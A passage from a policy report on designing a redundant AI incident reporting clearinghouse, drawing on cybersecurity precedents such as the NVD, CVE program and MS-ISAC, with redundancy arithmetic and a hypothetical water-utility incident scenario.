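Every arrangement described so far depends on something its operator does not control, such as a federal contract, an act of Congress or news coverage. The table below compares all eight. Only the four in cybersecurity have lost much capacity, so for the AI arrangements the table mostly lists threats rather than actual losses.

| Case | What it lost | What stopped | What continued, and why |
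|---|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | Its contractor and about half its money | Most enrichment | Intake, because software copies the records from a separate program |
| CVE program | Nearly its contract | Nothing | All its work, because CISA could use an option already in the contract |
| MS-ISAC | Its federal money | Free membership and the election center | The operations center, because its parent nonprofit had other income and some members paid |
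| CISA and its legal tools | A third of its staff, its confirmed director and, twice, the 2015 information-sharing law | The review board's investigations, and some alerts and briefings | Orders and advisories, because an acting director can approve them |
| White House reporting channel | Nothing yet, but it has no basis in statute | Nothing, though it still has no reporting rule | Developers' disclosures, which began without it |
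| California, New York and EU duties | Nothing yet, but Congress could override the state laws | Nothing known | The duty to report, because it does not depend on an office's staffing |
| AI incident databases | Free hosting, in one case | Nothing | Collection, because it relies on public news and small private budgets |
| Sharing between AI companies | Federal antitrust guidelines | Nothing known | Private warnings, because members benefit from them |

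In the cyber cases, the work that stopped or shrank needed trained people and outside contacts. The work that continued was automatic, or somebody had arranged in advance for it to continue. These cases drew attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such systems fail, but they suggest which functions most need a backup.

### Five designs against five failures

A government that wants an AI incident clearinghouse has at least five options:

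- **One public agency** receives and analyzes every report. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed an AI incident hub of this kind, which NIST would probably manage.
- **A nonprofit on a public contract** does the work, as MITRE does for the CVE program.
- **A member-funded center** charges fees, as the MS-ISAC now does.
- **A federation** of independent recipients shares one system of identifiers.
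- **A legal duty with several recipients** obliges companies to report to more than one named body, and a non-governmental archive keeps copies. Nobody has built this, although New York's requirement to copy the state on federal reports is a step toward it.

The next table shows how each design would hold up under a funding cut, a contract lapse, a leadership vacancy, an expired law and a tenfold rise in reports. The entries are inferences from the eight cases. A tenfold rise is realistic. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General projected that the year's CVE records would pass 60,000, nearly ten times the number a decade earlier, and the actual total has since gone far higher.

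| Design | Funding cut | Contract lapse | Vacancy | Expired law | Tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public agency | Analysis shrinks | Analysis stops if contractors do it | Routine work continues, big decisions wait | Companies may share less | Large backlog |
| Nonprofit on a public contract | Work shrinks unless it has a reserve | Work stops unless it has a reserve | Little effect, unless a renewal is due | Companies may share less | Large backlog |
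| Member-funded center | No direct effect, but members' own budgets may fall | Members leave one at a time | Little effect | Existing members carry on, newcomers hesitate | Backlog or higher fees |
| Federation | One recipient shrinks | One recipient stops | One recipient slows | Sharing falls in one country | Backlogs at the smaller recipients |
| Legal duty with several recipients | Reports arrive, and others can read them | Same | Same | Duty ends, archive remains | Reports arrive, but most wait |

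A single agency is the easiest to hold accountable and to trust with secrets. Under the proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. But incident response would then depend on one budget and one chain of command. An agency may also be allowed to do a job without being required to. Moira Bergen, who leads cyber policy work for Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said CISA was authorized to run the CVE program but "not specifically tasked with doing it", as DiMolfetta reported. She said this makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency accountable. A law creating an AI incident office should therefore require it to do specific tasks by specific dates.

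A nonprofit can keep its staff during a government shutdown or vacancy if its funders have already paid it. It can also save money and accept grants from several governments. It is most vulnerable when its main contract ends.

A member-funded center can still lose much of its coverage at once, even though it replaces one big contract with thousands of mostly smaller ones. Texas bought a statewide MS-ISAC membership for more than 6,000 public bodies, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*, and it ran only through November 2026. If a state that size did not renew, thousands of them would lose coverage on the same day. A recession would also squeeze most state and local budgets in the same year.

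GCVE, the decentralized numbering system from Luxembourg, comes closest to a working federation. GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System* (2025) says participants publish records "without depending on a central bottleneck". The CVE program may be moving in this direction too. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA described a model in which organizations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would each oversee the numbering authorities near them, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). A federation can keep working if it loses any one member. But no member has to handle the reports that all of them find inconvenient, and companies don't have to report at all.

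A legal duty solves that last problem, and having several recipients can improve the data even when none of them has failed. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%.

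The archive needs to get its copies directly from companies because news reports are too slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found an average reporting delay of 170 days in the self-driving car data it analyzed. A water utility that relied on news reports could have waited more than five months for a warning it needed within two weeks.

In this comparison, the legal duty to report to several recipients holds up best, mainly because companies have to keep reporting when one office fails. Its two serious weaknesses are that a legislature can repeal or override it and that, like every other design, it cannot analyze ten times as many reports without new methods or rules for choosing which ones to analyze.

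### The arithmetic of redundancy

Two recipients are safer than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Engineers often estimate the benefit with the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes as the most widely used model for this purpose. It divides the failures of each channel into those that affect only that channel and those with a shared cause, which disable every channel at once. If each of two channels has a yearly failure probability *p*, and a share *b* of failures is common to both, the chance of losing both in a year is about

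*bp + ((1 − b)p)²*

The first part is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both channels happen to fail separately in the same year. The inputs below are illustrative because there is no good data on how often incident offices fail.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of losing every channel in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, *p* = 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Two channels, nothing shared | 0.10² | 1% |
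| Two channels, *b* = 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.09² | 1.8% |
| Two channels, *b* = 0.3 | 0.03 + 0.07² | 3.5% |
| Three channels, *b* = 0.3 | 0.03 + 0.07³ | 3.0% |
| Two channels, nothing shared, but the backup fails twice as often | 0.10 × 0.20 | 2% |

Over ten years, the chance of at least one year without any working channel is about 10% if nothing is shared and 30% if *b* is 0.3.

In a paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that a few extra backups can make an organization far more reliable at a modest cost. This is true when the backups fail independently, because adding a second backup then cuts the risk of total failure from 1% to 0.1%. When they share 30% of their failures, a second backup hardly helps. Reducing the shared portion from 30% to 10% helps much more, as does choosing a less reliable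 backup that has nothing in common with the main office. A small foreign nonprofit may therefore be a better backup for a federal agency than another federal agency.

For industrial equipment, *b* is usually small. Rausand describes a standard checklist that gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. For two federal offices, *b* is probably much higher, because they depend on the same Congress and budget year. Rausand suggests finding shared causes by looking for similarities, such as the same staff, procedures or location. For incident offices, the most important similarities are shared funders, contractors and data. The NVD and CISA's parallel program used the same contractor, CISA had also paid for half of the NVD, and several AI incident databases draw on the same news.

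The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel completely, but CISA planned to keep about a third of its staff at work during the 2025 shutdown. The model also applies to only one function at a time, because CISA's program was a backup for the NVD's severity scores but not, after 2024, for its product statements.

### A working design

The most useful starting point is a proposal by Dixon and Frase, published by Georgetown's CSET, that combines three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organizations and individuals could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups could file reports through their own accessible channel. Reports would go to an independent outside body, such as an agency or a professional association.

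Each kind of reporting covers a gap in another. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed many incidents, but a mandatory system misses whatever its definitions leave out, such as the first water utility's near miss. In Dixon and Frase's "federated" framework, one government body sets minimum requirements for agencies and nonprofits to adapt, which is more centralized than the federation described above. They want central rules because US states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to combine the states' data.

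Their proposal is mainly about covering more incidents and keeping the data consistent. The design below adds protections against lost capacity, most of them inferred from the cases.

| Element | Minimum version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Common report format | One form that every recipient accepts | Proposal by CSET |
| Identifiers from several bodies | Each recipient numbers reports under its own prefix | Practice of GCVE |
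| Copies in more than one country | Three holders with different funders | Inference from the AI Incident Database's full downloads |
| Automatic rerouting | Software sends the report onward if nobody acknowledges it | Inference from the federal guidance's three separate recipients |
| Overlapping contracts | A new team starts six months before the old one leaves | Inference from the NVD's lapse |
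| Operating reserve | Six months of costs | Inference from the MS-ISAC's survival |
| Triage rules | Written and tested before a surge | Inference from NIST's late change of policy |
| Published service measures | Monthly counts of reports received and analyzed | Inference from the NVD's silence and the CVE program's plans |

A follow-up from CSET sets out standard components for an incident report, starting with the type of incident. CSET wrote them for mandatory reports but also meant them to guide the other two kinds. A shared format lets a second office take over without converting the first office's data, which NIST could not do with CISA's data in 2024.

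The clearinghouse could copy GCVE's prefixes for its identifiers. VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System* gives the example of VulDB itself, a vulnerability database with the prefix 100, whose record 305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076. An AI incident recipient with the prefix 7 could call its 45th report of 2027 AI-7-2027-45 without asking anyone. Someone would still have to hand out the prefixes, but if that office closed, only new recipients would have to wait. Recipients would also need to cross-reference reports of the same event, since two of them could easily each give it a number.

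The copies should be in at least two legal systems, and once a year the holders should practice restoring the database from them. At least one holder needs a working intake form of its own, so new reports can still come in.

The software would send each ordinary report to a lead recipient first and move down a list if no person acknowledged it within, say, four hours. Automatic replies should not count, because a closed office's mail server can still send them. Sending each report to every recipient at once would be simpler but would encourage each office to assume that another was dealing with it.

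Each contract needs to overlap with the next for as long as it takes to train new analysts, which was about six months at NIST. The overlap adds about 10% to the cost of a five-year contract. A cheaper version would split the work between two companies whose contracts end in different years. If one contract lapsed, the office would lose half of its analysts instead of all of them, and the two companies would be less likely to fail at the same time.

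A reserve can keep a clearinghouse running through unplanned funding gaps. Six months of operating costs would have covered either the NVD's three months without a contract or the 76-day DHS shutdown. A clearinghouse that costs $6 million a year would need $3 million, which it could build up in five years by saving $600,000 a year. Federal agencies can seldom do this because most annual appropriations expire, so a nonprofit would usually have to hold the reserve.

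Triage rules matter most when reports surge. Suppose an office can analyze 1,000 reports a month and 10,000 start to arrive. By the backlog equation, its queue would grow by 9,000 a month. If its rules mark 300 reports as urgent, it can analyze all of those and 700 others. Perhaps 500 of the 700 should be a random sample of the 9,700 reports that the rules set aside. If five of the 500 turn out to be urgent, the rules are probably missing about 97 urgent reports a month and need to change. The office could use the other 200 analyses for reports that somebody asks it to reconsider.

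Lindsey Cerkovnik, then CISA's vulnerability response chief, made a similar point about software flaws. Government Executive reported that she expected the CVE program to keep up with the growing volume but was more worried about whether organizations could tell which flaws were urgent. Some flaws can wait for a system's next major upgrade, while others need action within days. For AI incidents, the rules could put possible physical harm first, followed by faults that may affect many customers.

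Finally, the office should publish how many reports it received, acknowledged and analyzed each month, and the age of its oldest unread urgent report. When the inspector general surveyed people who had complained about the NVD, 90% were dissatisfied with how often NIST gave updates on the backlog. At the end of 2025, NIST's latest update was more than nine months old. Software could calculate the office's figures and post them on another organization's website, so that updates would continue even when the office's staff were not working.

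### One report during a shutdown

Suppose this system exists in 2027 and CISA is the lead recipient for incidents at water utilities. The government has been shut down for 20 days when the AI agent at the first utility orders several times the normal dose of chlorine.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:40 a.m. | The night operator, having shut off the pump, fills in the common form on a phone. The nonprofit archive's intake software gives the report the number AI-7-2027-45, saves copies in three countries and sends it to CISA. |
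| 6:40 a.m. | Nobody at CISA has acknowledged the report, so the software sends it to the state's emergency office and the nonprofit's duty analyst. |
| 7:15 a.m. | The analyst acknowledges it and marks it urgent, because people could get hurt and other utilities may use the same agent. |
| 10:00 a.m. | The analyst reaches the vendor, which confirms the recent model update. It reveals that 140 utilities use the agent, under two brand names. |
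| 1:00 p.m. | The water sector's ISAC sends all 140 an advisory with the report's number, telling them to switch to manual dosing. |
| Wednesday | The developer rolls back the update. |
| Two weeks later | The second utility is still dosing by hand while its staff check the repaired agent. Nobody gets sick. |
| After the shutdown | CISA receives the complete file and decides whether to investigate. |

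The four-hour wait was acceptable because the operator had already stopped the pump. If people are already ill, the form should send the report to every recipient at once.

The duty analyst's pay had to come from money that did not depend on Congress that month, either the reserve or another funder's. Without it, the system would have automatically rerouted the report from one inbox that nobody was reading to another. Rerouting costs little to build, so a government might be tempted to add it and skip the reserve.

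The plan was most fragile at 10 a.m. If the vendor's lawyers had refused to name its customers or the second brand, the ISAC could have sent only a general warning to every water system it knew. The second utility might not have recognized its own agent from the description.

### Powers that need a government

Only a government can compel a vendor to hand over its customer list, which a nonprofit would have to request. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security* (Ortega, 2025) describes how such powers might work for the most extreme risks. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering the event. A government agency could coordinate emergency containment,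 examine the model and its documentation, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

A private body could do some of this by agreement. Members of a clearinghouse could promise to report within 24 hours and let investigators examine their models. But a company that faced an embarrassing investigation could leave, and one that never joined wouldn't be bound by those promises. A private body also can't give anyone legal protection or order a developer to withdraw a model.

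A backup for these powers therefore has to be another public body. A state that regulates water utilities can order them to switch to manual dosing while CISA is closed, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers that sell in Europe. A statute could also give a second agency the power to demand logs if the first failed to act within 48 hours. These are inferences, and a rule like that would be hard to write, since a president could probably keep both agencies from acting.

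Some of the state's work can wait if the evidence survives. Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems could have something like a flight recorder to capture technical data and the system's surroundings during an incident. If a law also required companies to keep those records for two years, an agency that was closed or short of staff could still investigate later. Stored records would not help with urgent warnings, but they would protect the kind of slow review of past incidents that DHS ended when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board.

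### Objections

**Cost and duplication.** A second team costs money every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a backup costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of a year without service from 10% to 3.5%. The backup is worth paying for only if a year without service would do more than about $31 million in damage (2 ÷ 0.065). For a database with 300,000 users, like the NVD, that is roughly $100 per user, which seems easy to exceed. For an office that receives a few dozen reports a year, the backup's value depends on whether one of those reports could prevent a disaster.

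Some duplication is plainly waste. The inspector general estimated that NIST could free up about $800,000 over two years by scoring fewer flaws that others had already scored. Landau and Chisholm therefore go too far in *The Arrogance of Optimism* when they call efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration. *Redundancy as a Strategy in Disaster Response Systems*, a study of three large wildfires, separates duplication from three other kinds of redundancy: backup, cross-functionality and cross-checking. An incident system could save money by using a different kind for each task. It could keep duplicate records, since storage is cheap. It could also train two teams to do each other's work and have a second analyst check only the most serious cases.

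**Conflicting warnings.** One recipient might tell a utility to shut down the agent while another says to lower its maximum dose. Frightened operators may then do nothing until the experts agree. To reduce this risk, the recipients could let one body, usually the sector's ISAC, recommend what to do, while the others add technical findings under the same incident number. If they still disagreed, the more cautious advice could apply for the first 24 hours. Some disagreement is useful because it can expose a mistake that one office working alone would have published.

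Keeping more copies of a record gives attackers more places to target. If each holder had a 2% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two holders and nearly 10% with five. The holders should split each record so that the public part can be copied widely, while the reporter's name, the details of an attack and confidential facts about the model stay with only two of them. This makes the sensitive part easier to lose, but it is probably the right choice for a record that could help somebody misuse a model.

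**Industry capture.** AI developers have the most money to give, and a clearinghouse that depended on them might play down their failures. Shared funding helps only if no single donor gives enough to have leverage over the clearinghouse. A charge set by law, like New York's, is better because a company can't withhold it to punish an unwelcome finding. The operator should also publish its rules for accepting records and keep funders out of decisions about individual ones. Government funders need the same limits, since an agency may not want its own AI failures in the database.

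**Exclusion.** The MS-ISAC's experience suggests that fees would shut out many small utilities, schools and hospitals, so filing a report and receiving an urgent warning should be free for everyone. The clearinghouse could charge for extras, such as monitoring equipment or early access to data, but these may not bring in enough money. Free service would then depend on a levy or taxes, which a legislature can cut.

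The most troubling objection is that a good private backup could make it easier to cut the public agency. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, political scientist Scott Sagan's study of security at nuclear facilities, warns that adding guards can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Sagan described three ways this could happen: one failure may affect all the guards, each guard may leave the work to others, or managers may feel so safe that they take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three.

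Cutting an agency because a nonprofit could replace it would reflect that false sense of safety. DHS has already done the reverse, calling the MS-ISAC's work redundant while CISA itself was shrinking. In the formula, building a backup can raise *p* for the main channel. If *p* doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 for both channels and *b* stayed at 0.3, the chance of losing both would rise from 3.5% to 8%, close to the original 10% risk with one channel and no backup.

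Congress could make such cuts less attractive by requiring the agency's department to pay the nonprofit for each takeover, so that neglecting the agency would save little. It could also limit each takeover to six months and require a public notice when one begins. DHS's treatment of the MS-ISAC shows that a department may still refuse to pay. But without a backup, the operator's report in the example above would have sat unread for the rest of the shutdown, and the second utility would have had no warning.
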